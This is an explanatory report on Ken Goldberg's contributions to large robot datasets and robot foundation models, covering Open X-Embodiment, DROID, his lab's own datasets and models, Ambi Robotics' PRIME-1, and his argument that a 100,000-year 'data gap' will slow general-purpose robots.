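# Ken Goldberg's part in large robot datasets and robot foundation models

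## What are Open X-Embodiment and DROID, and what did Goldberg's lab contribute?

Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, where he holds a distinguished chair in engineering and directs the robotics lab AUTOLab, according to RoboBusiness' conference profile *Ken Goldberg*. He co-authored Open X-Embodiment and DROID, two large public collections of recordings of robots at work, which researchers use to train other robots.

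Labs use these collections to train a *policy*, the program or trained network that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. They usually do this by imitation, in which the network receives many examples of a task and learns to output the motions that went with the camera images. Each example is a *trajectory*, a recording of one attempt at a task that includes the images, the robot's motions and often a written instruction. Many trajectories come from *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot by remote control. Each trajectory belongs to a particular *embodiment*, a robot body with its own arm, gripper and cameras. Motions that suit one body may be wrong for another, so labs have usually trained a separate policy for every robot and every application. A *robot foundation model*, or generalist policy, is instead one large model trained on varied data and meant to serve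 many tasks and often many robots. If it takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions, it is a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA.

Large language models had the text of the web to learn from. Robots have no equivalent, because a policy needs actions as well as observations, according to *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024). A cooking video shows what happened but not the commands that would make a robot arm do the same. Collecting that data means buying a robot, moving it safely out of the laboratory, and paying a person to steer it. Even the largest robot datasets were therefore far smaller than the benchmark datasets in computer vision, which have 5 to 18 million items, and in language processing, which have 1.5 to 4.5 billion, according to *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023). Robot datasets were also narrow, covering one room,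 one set of objects, or a handful of tasks.

### Open X-Embodiment

Each lab's data might be too narrow on its own, so Open X-Embodiment pooled data from many labs to cover more robots and surroundings. O'Neill and colleagues converted 60 existing datasets from 34 labs to one file format and released them together. The combined dataset has over a million real trajectories from 22 embodiments, including single arms, two-armed robots and four-legged robots.

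The pooled data is spread unevenly across robots and skills. The Franka arm, common in research labs, appears in the most datasets, but the xArm and Google's own robot supply the most trajectories because a few of their datasets are very large. Most of the skills are forms of picking things up and putting them down, though there are many less common ones, such as wiping and assembling. O'Neill and colleagues count 527 skills and 160,266 tasks, but such counts depend heavily on the definition. Khazatsky and colleagues counted only the distinct verbs in the instructions and found 217 in the same collection.

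A common file format does not make the robots alike. To train one network on all of them, O'Neill and colleagues also needed a common form for the input and the output. For the input they chose one camera view per dataset and resized it. For the output they used seven numbers, which describe the robot's "end-effector", usually a gripper:

- three for position (x, y and z);
- three for orientation (roll, pitch and yaw);
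- one for how far the gripper is open.

Open X-Embodiment rescaled the seven action values within each dataset and divided each one's range into 256 steps, so the network chooses from a fixed set of values instead of computing an exact one. An eighth output ends the attempt. Running the policy on a given robot requires reversing the rescaling for that robot.

This alignment is coarse, as O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge. They did not align the coordinate frames across datasets, so "x" can point in different directions on different robots. They also did not standardize whether a number means a position, a change of position or a velocity. For example, the AUTOLab recordings store changes of position, while a cable-routing dataset from another Berkeley group stores velocities. The same seven numbers may therefore move two robots differently. Surprisingly, the network worked even though it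 had to infer from recent images which robot it was controlling and which convention applied, since its only other input was the instruction.

### The AUTOLab UR5 dataset

Goldberg's lab contributed a dataset by Lawrence Yunliang Chen, Simeon Adebola and Goldberg to Open X-Embodiment. In it, a UR5, a six-jointed industrial arm, performs four tasks: moving a stuffed animal from one container to another, sweeping a cloth, stacking cups, and picking up and placing a bottle. The bottle task is the hard one because it requires a precise grasp and a rotation in space. A person steered the arm with a SpaceMouse, a knob that one can push and twist in every direction.

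TensorFlow's catalogue lists *berkeley_autolab_ur5* as having 896 training trajectories and 104 test trajectories. Each step contains colour images from a camera in the scene and another at the robot's hand, a depth image, fifteen numbers describing the robot's state, and the written instruction. The action consists of the changes in position and orientation and a gripper command, which is 1 for closing, −1 for opening and 0 for no change.

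AUTOLab's thousand trajectories make up about 0.1% of the more than one million in Open X-Embodiment, but its dataset had a larger role in the experiments than its size suggests. It was one of the twelve sources in the training mix and one of five small datasets on which O'Neill and colleagues tested whether pooling data helps.

### What the pooled data did for robots

The tests used two existing Google designs, retrained on the pooled data. The smaller model, RT-1-X, has 35 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It takes the last 15 images and an instruction and outputs an action. RT-2-X is a VLA with 55 billion parameters. It started as a model trained on images and text from the web, and was then trained on a roughly equal mix of web and robot data to output robot actions as text. Both models were trained on data from nine robot arms rather than all 22 embodiments,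 because the collection was still growing during the experiments.

O'Neill and colleagues ran 3,600 trials on six robots. They compared the new models with the method each dataset's creators had developed for it and with an RT-1 network trained on that dataset alone. RT-1 and RT-1-X have the same architecture, so any difference in their performance comes from the added data.

The added data helped on the small datasets. The tests covered kitchen manipulation, cable routing, door opening, the AUTOLab UR5 tasks, and play-like tasks with toy blocks and drawers. RT-1-X beat the creators' method on four of the five, and its mean success rate was 50% higher than that of either comparison model. This is a relative increase, so a rise from 40% to 60% would count as 50%.

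The small model did worse on robots that already had plenty of data. The tests used Bridge, a household dataset recorded on a light arm called the WidowX, and Google's data for its robot.

| Test | Creators' method | RT-1, one dataset | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge tasks, tested at Stanford | 13% | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| Bridge tasks, tested at Berkeley | 13% | 30% | 27% | 30% |
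| Six skills on the Google robot | – | 92% | 73% | 91% |

RT-1-X fell below RT-1 in every row. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, meaning that a network of 35 million parameters is too small to absorb so much varied data. They conclude from the last column that pooling can also help robots that already have a lot of data, if the model is large enough. The table only partly supports this, because RT-2-X is ahead of RT-1 in one row and about level in the other two. RT-2-X also differs from RT-1 in size and web training, as well as in robot data.

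A cleaner comparison is between RT-2-X and RT-2, a model of the same size with the same web training, but with robot data only from the Google robot. On unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2-X scored 61% and RT-2 scored 62%. The other robots' data did not help in these tests, presumably because the web training had already enabled the models to generalize in this way.

The large effect appeared in what O'Neill and colleagues call emergent skills. They tested the Google robot on tasks that appear in the Bridge dataset, recorded on the smaller WidowX arm, but not in the Google robot's own data. RT-2 succeeded in 27.3% of trials and RT-2-X in 75.8%. When they retrained RT-2-X without the Bridge data, the rate dropped to 42.8%, so about two thirds of the gain depended on that dataset and the rest came from other data in the pool. This is the paper's best evidence that a skill can pass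 from one robot to another through shared data.

It is also evidence of how much training on the robot data depended on other data. A version of RT-2-X with 5 billion parameters scored 48.7% on the emergent skills when it started from the web-trained model, but 0% when it was trained from scratch on the same robot data. A short history of images also helped, raising the 5-billion-parameter version's score from 14.5% to 44.4%.

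O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the models on robots absent from the training data or on robots with very different sensors or motors, and that they offer no rule for predicting when data from one robot will help another.

### DROID

Pooling existing datasets does not fix their shortcomings. Most of those in Open X-Embodiment had each been recorded on a few tabletops in a single lab, and Khazatsky and colleagues counted only about 300 distinct scenes in the whole collection. For DROID, they recorded new data, mainly to cover a wider variety of places. In twelve months, 50 people collected 76,000 successful trajectories, averaging about 17 seconds each and totaling 350 hours, in 564 scenes and 52 buildings across North America, Asia and Europe. DROID had about one eighteenth as many trajectories as Open X-Embodiment had at the time, but nearly twice as many scenes.

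The count of 564 scenes is fairly strict. A new scene required a real change of workspace, such as another room or another corner of the kitchen, and new objects or a new tablecloth did not count. The raw logs contained 2,080 scene numbers, which Khazatsky and colleagues reduced by removing duplicates.

DROID avoided the problem of mismatched robots by using the same robot at every site. Thirteen institutions built a total of 18 identical stations, each with a Franka Panda arm, a two-fingered gripper, two stereo cameras on tripods, a third on the wrist, and virtual-reality controllers for steering the arm. Each station sat on a wheeled, height-adjustable desk and ran off a single power cable, so researchers could roll it into somebody's kitchen.

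DROID's operators wheeled the robot to a new place, calibrated the cameras and typed in every task that the scene allowed. The software then picked one at random for each recording, because operators choosing for themselves would favour easy tasks and the nearest objects. It also occasionally prompted them to nudge the robot's base, move a camera, change the lighting, or add and remove objects. They moved the robot again after about 20 minutes or up to 100 trajectories. Crowd workers later wrote up to three instructions for each recording. The release also includes about 16,000 failed attempts, which are not counted in the total of 76,000.

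To test whether the data were useful, Khazatsky and colleagues chose six tasks in four locations: closing a waffle maker, putting a bag of crisps on a plate, putting an apple in a pot and the lid on the pot, toasting, tidying a desk, and cooking lentils. For each task, they recorded 50 to 150 demonstrations and trained a separate diffusion policy, which refines random numbers step by step into a short sequence of motions. One version of each policy was trained only on that task's demonstrations. The others used *co-training*, in which half of each training batch came from the task's demonstrations and half from a large general dataset, either DROID or Open X-Embodiment. The researchers tested each version ten times per task in familiar conditions and ten times in changed ones, for example with clutter on the table or a different object to toast.

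Co-training with DROID beat the next best method by 22 percentage points in familiar conditions and by 17 in changed ones. The lentil task requires taking the lid off a pan, pouring in the lentils and turning on the stove. The other policies tended to fail after one or two of these steps, and only the policy co-trained with DROID finished consistently.

Each method had 60 attempts per condition, ten at each of six tasks. With 60 attempts, a success rate near one half has a standard error of about six points, so the 22-point gap is fairly solid and the 17-point gap somewhat less so. Part of DROID's lead over Open X-Embodiment may also come from the test hardware rather than the variety of DROID's scenes. All the tests ran on DROID stations, with the same arm and cameras that recorded DROID, whereas Open X-Embodiment's data comes from many kinds of robot.

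A second experiment avoids the difficulty because both of its training sets come from DROID. Khazatsky and colleagues took 7,362 trajectories from the 20 scenes with the most recordings, and the same number at random from the whole dataset. They co-trained policies on each set and tested them in changed conditions. The random sample, which covered a wider range of scenes, gave better results even though the robot and the amount of data were the same. This suggests that a lab with a limited budget would do better to move its robot often than to record more in one place. The full dataset, ten times as large, matched or beat the samples on all three tasks that allow the comparison.

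None of the DROID policies worked without training data from the task itself. One open question Khazatsky and colleagues list is how to train a policy that can act in a new scene without demonstrations from that scene.

### Who did what

Both papers have very long author lists, and a listed author may have worked on the project for a year or only advised occasionally. The traceable contribution of Goldberg's lab to Open X-Embodiment is the UR5 dataset, credited to Chen, Adebola and Goldberg. The collection also includes 960 Franka trajectories from a separate project on robot pre-training. Ilija Radosavovic led that project, and Goldberg, Trevor Darrell and Jitendra Malik were among the co-authors.

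According to the appendix on roles in the DROID paper, Alexander Khazatsky and Karl Pertsch led the project, Chelsea Finn of Stanford was lead advisor, and Goldberg was one of 17 further advisors. The clearest record of hands-on work by Goldberg's lab is in the entries for Chen, who is listed as an engineer who helped build the software for collecting data and training policies, as a "lab lead" who coordinated collection in his own lab, and as a data collector. On a personal website dating from the second year of his doctorate, Chen names Goldberg as his advisor and AUTOLab as his lab.

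Not all of Berkeley's contribution came from Goldberg. Malik and Sergey Levine, also Berkeley professors, are on the same list of advisors, and four other Berkeley researchers besides Chen coordinated collection in their labs. In Open X-Embodiment, the most striking result depends on the Bridge data, which came from Levine and his co-authors, not AUTOLab. Goldberg's part in the two projects was modest. His lab contributed a small dataset that proved useful as a test, he was one of the advisors, and his student did a good deal of the practical work on DROID.

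### Where the data are now

RT-1-X and RT-2-X are now outdated, and their success rates are a poor measure of what robots can do today. Researchers still use and extend the recordings. The Open X-Embodiment collection has since grown to about 2.4 million episodes and now includes DROID.

A newer project, OXE-AugE, builds on the AUTOLab recordings. The dataset listing Claru's *berkeley_autolab_ur5_train_400_500* (2025) describes a set of 100 episodes from the project, with versions of the trajectories for nine robots, including the Franka Panda and the UR5 itself. This approach also addresses the differences between robot bodies, but it does so by giving a network the same task on several arms. In 2023, the network had to work out for itself what motions on different arms had in common.

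Robot datasets have grown so large that storing and loading them has become a problem. In 2025, Goldberg, Chen and others presented Robo-DM, a system for managing large robot datasets (Balakrishna, 2025). It is one of several tools that AUTOLab has built for such data.

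## Which datasets and general-purpose models has his lab built itself?

AUTOLab has also led many data projects of its own, most of which try to avoid having a person steer a robot through every example.

### Dex-Net

The Dexterity Network, or Dex-Net, predates the current interest in robot foundation models and covers only one skill, grasping. One earlier project had run up to 14 robot arms for two months to record 800,000 grasping data points. In *Dex-Net 2.0*, Mahler, Liang and colleagues (2017) computed their examples instead.

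Mahler and colleagues started with 1,500 3D models of objects. On each one they sampled up to 100 grasps, each a pair of points on opposite sides of the object that a two-fingered gripper could squeeze. They used a physical model to score how well each grasp would hold the object against outside forces and twists. Because a real robot never knows exactly where things are, they averaged the score over random errors in the object's position, the gripper's position and the friction. A grasp counted as good if its score passed a threshold and the gripper did not hit the object or the table. They also rendered depth images, which record distance instead of colour, of the objects lying on a table. Pairing these images with the grasps gave 6.7 million examples, about 21% of them good.

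A network learned from these examples to estimate Q(u, y), the probability that grasp u will succeed given depth image y. On the real robot, the software samples several hundred candidate grasps from a new depth image and the network scores them. The arm then carries out the highest-scoring grasp that it can reach without hitting the table. This requires no 3D model of the object in front of the robot.

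The first test used eight 3D-printed objects with deliberately awkward shapes. A version of the network with extra synthetic training on those objects succeeded in 93% of 80 attempts. The older method of matching the image to a stored 3D model scored 95%, but took 2.6 seconds per grasp, compared with the network's 0.8. On ten unfamiliar household objects, the network scored 80% and the matching method 52%. On 40 further household objects, the network succeeded in 94% of 100 attempts. Of the 69 grasps to which it gave a better than 50% chance of success, 68 succeeded. Each object lay alone on the table, so these results do not cover piles, but they show that a network trained only on synthetic examples can grasp real objects.

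### Three models that output motions

Dex-Net chooses a grasp and leaves the arm's movement to conventional software. The lab's later models also output the movements, so they need recordings of whole movements. Radosavovic, Shi and colleagues collected 20,000 such recordings in nine months, without teleoperation, for *Robot Learning with Sensorimotor Pre-training* (2023). A script generated the positions and moved the arm for picking up and stacking cubes. For picking objects out of a bin, the robot used a grasp planner that Vishal Satish, Jeffrey Mahler and Goldberg had published in 2019, so the lab's earlier work on grasping supplied training data for the new network.

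Radosavovic and colleagues trained the network by masked prediction, a method from language processing in which a model fills in missing words. They split each time step of a recording into five pieces: the images from three cameras, the positions of the arm's joints and the action. They hid 70 to 90% of the pieces at random, and the network predicted them from the rest. It could use the images before and after a missing action to fill it in, so it learned how actions change what the cameras record. This training required no written instructions or labels. The researchers then fine-tuned the network, training it further on one task. At this stage they hid the last action, so the network had to predict what the robot should do next.

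Pre-training helped most on stacking, the hardest task, where it as much as doubled the success rate. In another lab, with different cameras and lighting, it raised the number of successes from 4 to 11 out of 16 attempts. In a test across robot types, a Franka arm succeeded 4 times in 16 without pre-training, 8 times after pre-training on xArm data, and 9 times after pre-training on the same amount of Franka data. Radosavovic and colleagues take this as evidence of transfer between robots, but with 16 attempts the difference between 4 and 8 could easily be due to chance.

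That network still needed more training for every new task. In *In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by using a demonstration as a prompt, like a worked example given to a chatbot. A person steers the robot through the new task once. The model receives a recording of this demonstration, followed by the current camera images, and continues the sequence by predicting the robot's next motions. To train the model, Fu and colleagues joined several recordings of the same task, used the first ones as the prompt, and graded its predictions only on the later ones.

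The lab tested its model on twelve picking and poking tasks that were not in the training data, half of them with unfamiliar objects. The model scored 79%, counting a correct pick with a failed placement as half a success. Octo and OpenVLA, two robot foundation models that other groups trained on Open X-Embodiment, scored under 10% even after fine-tuning. The comparison is uneven because the lab's model received a demonstration of the task, while OpenVLA received only a written instruction.

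When Fu and colleagues trained the model only on about 2,000 DROID trajectories, it failed every test. With only 1,098 trajectories that they had recorded themselves, it scored 73%, and with both sets 79%. They attribute the failure with DROID alone to its many scenes that allow only one task, where a network can go for the only object without using the prompt. They had arranged their own scenes so that several tasks were always possible. The DROID sample was a small part of the full dataset, but the result suggests that recording in a variety of places is not enough if a model can learn the tasks without using its prompt.

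Most VLAs rely on written instructions instead of demonstrations and build on a web-trained model. Fine-tuning such a model on robot data, which is far less varied, can damage what it had learned. *OTTER* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore leaves its web-trained model, CLIP, unchanged. CLIP encodes images and text so that a picture of a radish and the word "radish" get similar codes. OTTER divides each camera image into patches and compares every patch with every word of the instruction. For each word, it takes a weighted average of the patches, giving the most weight to those most similar to the word. If the instruction is to poke the radish, the average for "radish" comes mainly from the part of the image that shows the radish. A small network predicts the next 12 motions from these averages, the instruction and the arm's position.

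After training on 724 demonstrations, OTTER succeeded in 62% of attempts at unfamiliar pick-and-place tasks, compared with 12% for Octo and 9% for OpenVLA, both fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. OTTER's score fell to 15% when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP along with the rest of the model, and to 4% when they kept CLIP unchanged but skipped the word-by-word selection of patches, so both parts of the design were necessary.

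π0-FAST-DROID, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence fine-tuned on DROID, was a stronger competitor. It scored 61% on the same unfamiliar tasks without any of the lab's demonstrations, so OTTER had no real lead. When the tests also covered pouring, poking and drawers, OTTER averaged 67%, against 35% for π0-FAST-DROID fine-tuned on the lab's data. Pre-training OTTER on the shared Open X-Embodiment data helped, but much less than the way OTTER used CLIP. The pre-training raised OTTER's pick-and-place score from 62% to 73%, but its average over all four skills only from 67% to 70%.

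### Redrawing one robot as another

The lab tested all three of these models on Franka arms. A policy trained on one arm often fails on another, partly because the other arm looks different in the camera images. *Mirage* (2024) describes a method called cross-painting to address this. While the robot is working, software replaces it in each image with the robot from the training data, so that the policy receives the kind of picture it learned from. *RoVi-Aug* (2024), a project with Google DeepMind, applied the idea to the training data instead, using image generators called diffusion models to turn one robot into another in the recordings.

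Ji, Polavaram and colleagues (2025), in *OXE-AugE*, did this on a large scale, because just four types of robot account for over 85% of the real trajectories in Open X-Embodiment. They redrew 16 of its datasets with up to nine robots each. Their software works in four steps:

1. It finds the robot in each frame by combining an outline from a trained network with one that a simulator draws from the recorded arm positions.
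2. It erases the robot and fills in the background.
3. It makes a simulated robot of another type follow the same gripper path, and shifts that robot's base until the arm can reach the whole path. If no position works, it discards the recording.
4. It pastes the simulated robot into the frames.

The result is 4.4 million trajectories, more than three times as many as in the original collection. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA and π0 on Bridge's WidowX recordings, with and without the redrawn versions, then tested the models on a Franka arm. Adding the redrawn data improved success by 24% for OpenVLA and 45% for π0.

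Ji and colleagues are only partly right to describe these as gains on unseen combinations of robot and gripper. One test robot, the Franka with its standard gripper, was also one of the redrawn robots, and the other was the same arm with a different gripper. Their simulations are a stricter test because the training data didn't include one of the arms at all. Policies trained on the original robot and three redrawn ones did substantially better on the missing arm than policies trained on the original alone.

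When Ji and colleagues replaced the simulator with RoVi-Aug's diffusion method, success dropped by 27 to 30%, because the generated grippers were sometimes in the wrong position. The simulator avoids this error by always positioning the arm according to the recorded motion.

Redrawing adds robots but no new tasks, rooms or gripper paths, so 4.4 million of these trajectories are less useful than 4.4 million separate recordings. The method also assumes that every robot can do a task in the same way, which is reasonable for picking up a carrot with a two-fingered gripper but not for all tasks.

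### Training data without a robot

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Real2Render2Real*, needed only a phone to record a task, whereas redrawing a trajectory still requires a person to steer a real robot first. The user scans the objects and films a person doing the task once. Software builds a 3D model of each object, divides it into parts such as a drawer and its cabinet, and tracks how the parts move in the video. It also tracks the person's hand to work out which part to grasp, and calculates where a gripper could hold it.

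To get many demonstrations from one video, the software places the objects in new starting positions and adjusts the recorded path to fit. It calculates the joint motions that would move a robot's gripper along the new path, and renders the scene with varied lighting and camera angles. It does not simulate forces or friction, and once the gripper closes, the object moves with it. A single graphics card produced 51 demonstrations a minute, compared with 1.7 for a person steering the robot.

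Yu and colleagues trained two kinds of policy on five tasks, among them putting a mug on a coffee maker, turning off a tap and lifting a package with two arms. They ran 1,050 attempts on a real two-armed robot. Averaged over the five tasks, the success rates were:

| Training data for each task | Diffusion policy | π0-FAST, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 150 teleoperated demonstrations | 65% | 69% |
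| 150 rendered demonstrations | 39% | 15% |
| 1,000 rendered demonstrations | 68% | 79% |

One real demonstration was therefore worth several rendered ones, but rendered ones were easy enough to produce in larger numbers to make up the difference. Each figure rests on 75 attempts and has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the results support little beyond rough equality between the first and last rows. When the path was not bent, success on the mug task fell from 80% to zero for π0-FAST and from 53% to 7% for the diffusion policy. Combining real and rendered demonstrations raised the diffusion policy's success rate on that task to 87% but did not help π0-FAST.

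Because the method leaves out the physics, it cannot teach tasks that involve cloth or other soft objects, or pushing and sliding. It also ignores obstacles when it plans a path.

### Tools for stored recordings

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025) developed *Robo-DM* to reduce the cost of sharing robot datasets. Storing the 8.9 terabytes of Open X-Embodiment in Google's cloud costs $172 a month, and each full download costs the host between $172 and $1,540. Robo-DM puts all the data from a robot's attempt at a task into one file, much as a film file holds pictures, sound and subtitles, and compresses the images as video. This shrank AUTOLab's UR5 dataset from 76 gigabytes to 3.3. The compression loses some image detail, but in a pick-and-place test with the lab's prompt-based model, compressing the training data 75-fold did not reduce accuracy.

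In *Robo2VLM*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025) used robot data to test and train vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their software divides a recording into phases such as approach, contact and release, using the gripper's opening, its position and, where available, the force on it. It then generates multiple-choice questions about selected frames. The robot's sensors supply many of the answers, such as whether the gripper is open, so nobody has to label the images. The researchers produced 684,710 questions from 176,000 trajectories, including DROID's and AUTOLab's own. Each question has five options, so guessing would score about 20%. One version of LLaVA, an open model, scored 22%, and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 VL scored 38%. Those models are now old, but the method works with any recording that includes the sensor data.

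### PRIME-1

The largest robot dataset connected with Goldberg belongs to Ambi Robotics, where he is co-founder and chief scientist. The company makes machines that sort parcels in warehouses and record data as they work. In January 2025 it announced PRIME-1, a model trained on those recordings.

*PRIME-1*, by Satish, Mahler and Goldberg, describes a model trained in two stages. The model first learned from 10 million pairs of unlabelled images, each showing the same scene from two cameras, by reconstructing image data from one viewpoint to the other. The researchers then fine-tuned it to work out distances from a pair of images and to find places where suction cups could lift a single item out of a pile. In both jobs PRIME-1 interprets images and, unlike a VLA, does not output arm motions.

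Compared with the models Ambi had been using, PRIME-1 reduced the error in distance by 19% and the error in predicting whether a pick would succeed by 16%. When Satish and colleagues pre-trained on public image sets instead of warehouse images, the distance error was 23% higher. The distance error kept falling as they added warehouse data, and they had used only about a tenth of the company's data. They measured all this on test images and do not report how many fewer parcels the machines dropped.

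Satish and colleagues put Ambi Robotics' total at over 200,000 hours of robot operation, compared with 350 for DROID and 4,000 for Open X-Embodiment. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, writes that Ambi collected 22 years of robot data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages. The two figures agree if a year means 8,760 hours of continuous operation. In February 2026 Ambi Robotics (2026) reported over 250,000 hours and 150 million packages. By then it was also offering skills based on PRIME-1 for other manufacturers' warehouse robots, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

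These figures all come from the company, and Goldberg has a commercial interest in them. The data are proprietary, as he noted in a statement for Ambi Robotics that praised the model. The company also advertises "over 99.9% uptime", but uptime measures how often a machine is available, not its picking accuracy. Goldberg writes that the machines drop a package a few times an hour.

Ambi's hours are also hard to compare with those of the research datasets. DROID's hours come from many places and household tasks, while Ambi's come from machines that pick up parcels and put them down. Goldberg acknowledges that in package sorting the objects vary but the task and the surroundings hardly do.

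## Why does he doubt that more data alone will soon produce capable robots?

Even Ambi's hundreds of thousands of hours of data are small compared with the text used to train a large language model. Goldberg's August 2025 editorial in *Science Robotics* centers on this comparison.

Goldberg agrees with his opponents that general learning methods will eventually prevail in robotics, and disagrees only about when. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that such methods keep overtaking systems into which researchers have built their own understanding of a problem. Goldberg accepts this, but in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said that humanoid robots will not match the promises made for them in two years, five years or even ten.

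His main reason is the *data gap*. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images that train a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with motion commands, and the largest teleoperated dataset he knew of contained about one year of data. At that rate, he writes, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT is 100,000 years away.

### Three ways to get more data

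Goldberg objects to teleoperation because it is slow, skilled work in which a person chooses every motion. Eight hours of it produce eight hours of data. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, adds that each operator needs a robot and often cannot feel what the gripper is touching, which makes delicate handling hard to record. Only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

Simulation is much cheaper, and Goldberg grants that it works for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. Handling objects is harder to simulate because the outcome depends on tiny deformations, friction that varies across a surface, and exactly where edges meet. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Simulation did work for Dex-Net, but Dex-Net only had to choose a grasp, not control a long sequence of contacts.

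Goldberg says YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video. Some of it shows people cooking and folding laundry, but software cannot yet recover the exact three-dimensional motion of their fingers from flat images.

A recent experiment partly supports his doubts about human video. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models on a fixed amount of robot data plus 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours of first-person human video with known hand positions. Using all the video instead of 1% reduced a VLA's error in predicting a real robot's wrist movements by 20%, but did not consistently improve its predictions of finger positions. In a simulated kitchen, success rose from 38.3% to 43.8%. Each figure comes from 240 attempts, so the gain could be chance, though a second type of model improved by about as much. So human video helps with reaching, but much less with the fine finger work that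 Goldberg considers the main obstacle.

### GOFE and the data flywheel

Goldberg prefers a fourth source, robots already doing paid work. Most industrial robots repeat one motion all day, so a general model would learn little from their recordings. General-purpose robots would produce varied data, but they do not exist yet. He therefore proposes starting with a narrow job, such as sorting parcels, and moving on to related jobs as the robots improve. In this *data flywheel*, working robots record data that is used to improve them, and better robots can do more work and record more data. Ambi went from sorting parcels to stacking them, and he describes Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, as extending its cars' skills in the same way.

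The flywheel is hard to start because nobody will buy a robot that has not yet learned to do its job. Goldberg's solution is *good old-fashioned engineering*, or GOFE. He means modular methods based on geometry and physics, whose parts engineers can understand, test and replace separately. These *model-based* methods compute behaviour from an explicit description of the robot and its surroundings, whereas *model-free* methods learn it from data.

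One example is inverse kinematics, which works out the joint angles that will put a gripper at a given point. Take an arm that moves in a plane and has two links of lengths a and b. If the point is at distances x and y from the shoulder, the elbow must bend by an angle θ, where

cos θ = (x² + y² − a² − b²) / 2ab.

With two 50 cm links and a point 50 cm ahead and 50 cm to the left, the right-hand side is zero, so the elbow bends by 90 degrees. The formula holds for every point within reach and requires no training data. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *Combining cultures, from code to canvas*, Goldberg stressed that a model that works in one part of the workspace also works in another, whereas a trained network may need new examples there. But the formula cannot find a parcel in a camera image. Ambi combines methods of this kind with trained networks, and Goldberg has heard that Waymo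 does too.

### Where 100,000 years comes from

Goldberg credits the estimate to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, who posted it on X in November 2024. The following calculation is only an illustration, but it arrives at about the same figure. Suppose a language model trains on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that such models process, and that a token averages 0.75 words. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, estimated from 190 studies that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute. Reading without a break would then take

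15 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 238 ≈ 47 billion minutes ≈ 90,000 years.

Counted round the clock in the same way, DROID's 350 hours come to about 15 days. A dataset of 100,000 hours, the size Xiaomi reported in July 2026 for its model Xiaomi-Robotics-1, comes to 11.4 years.

The training data for both language models and robots is growing. The largest language models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Potter, and the research group Epoch AI estimates the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion, which would take 1.8 million years to read. For robots, Goldberg's figure rose from about one year in the editorial to between 10 and 100 years in his September 2026 interview with Scallan. These two figures do not give a growth rate, because the first describes the largest teleoperated dataset and the second describes all robot data. An abstract for one of his talks, on the MIT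 LIDS website, calls the gap between language and robot data "100,000x", but by his 2026 figures it is between 1,000x and 10,000x.

### How long would it take to close?

The prediction of 100,000 years assumes that people go on recording robot data at the same rate. Collection has already sped up a great deal. The data company Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours in less than a year, according to IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*. The answer depends almost entirely on whether such growth continues, as this illustration shows:

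| How robot data grow | Time to reach 100,000 years of data, starting from 10 | Starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4 years of data added every year | 8,800 years | 8,800 years |
| Total doubles every year | 13 years | 10 years |
| Total doubles every six months | 7 years | 5 years |

Doubling every six months has a precedent in the text datasets behind language models, which Potter reports have grown at that rate since the early 2010s. Goldberg's forecast that capable humanoids are more than ten years away roughly holds if robot data doubles every year, but not if it doubles every six months.

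People could also record the total, which is about 880 million hours, if some 440,000 of them worked full time for a year. That would be an enormous project, but its size is a matter of money and organization. Goldberg is right that eight hours of work yield only eight hours of data, but many people can record at the same time.

Chris Paxton, a roboticist, made a similar reply to Goldberg in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*. He aimed for 2 trillion tokens, the size of the language model Llama 2's training set, and assumed that a robot records only ten useful tokens a second. One robot running continuously would need about 6,300 years. Paxton raised this to 70,000 years to allow for idle time and useless recordings. A thousand robots would need 70 years. He then assumed that simulation and human video would each cut the time by a factor of ten, leaving 0.7 years at a cost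 of perhaps a billion dollars.

Dividing the data collection among a thousand robots is sound if they really record different things. The last hundredfold reduction, from simulation and human video, is much less certain. Paxton acknowledges that these sources might not combine to give it if the hard part is the physical contact between gripper and object. Goldberg thinks it is, and the finger results in *EgoStudy* also suggest this.

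Goldberg's own remedy, the flywheel, also depends on growth. At Ambi's average rate of about 5.5 years of data a year, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 18,000 years. The flywheel has an advantage over paid teleoperation because customers pay for the robots, so the fleet can grow without a research budget. But that is no reason to expect teleoperated data to stop growing.

### Is 100,000 years the right target?

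The comparison also treats an hour of reading and an hour of robot operation as equivalent, though they contain very different things. Measuring the data in another unit can reverse the result. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted in Scientific American, has said that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models have trained on, counting the information that reaches the child's eyes. Measured in years, the models have 25,000 times more data than the child. Much of what a child sees or a robot camera records is nearly the same from one moment to the next, so neither count measures how much there is to learn from it.

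Goldberg thinks robots need more data than language models do. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that sentences are sequences drawn from about 20,000 common words, while the possible motions in space are far more numerous. At ICRA 2026, a leading robotics conference, he said a humanoid has over 50 joint motions to control, counting its arms and two dexterous hands, according to the translated talk in Leiphone's *UC Berkeley Ken Goldberg 教授：具身数据规模落后十万年，你仍然相信数据万能吗？*.

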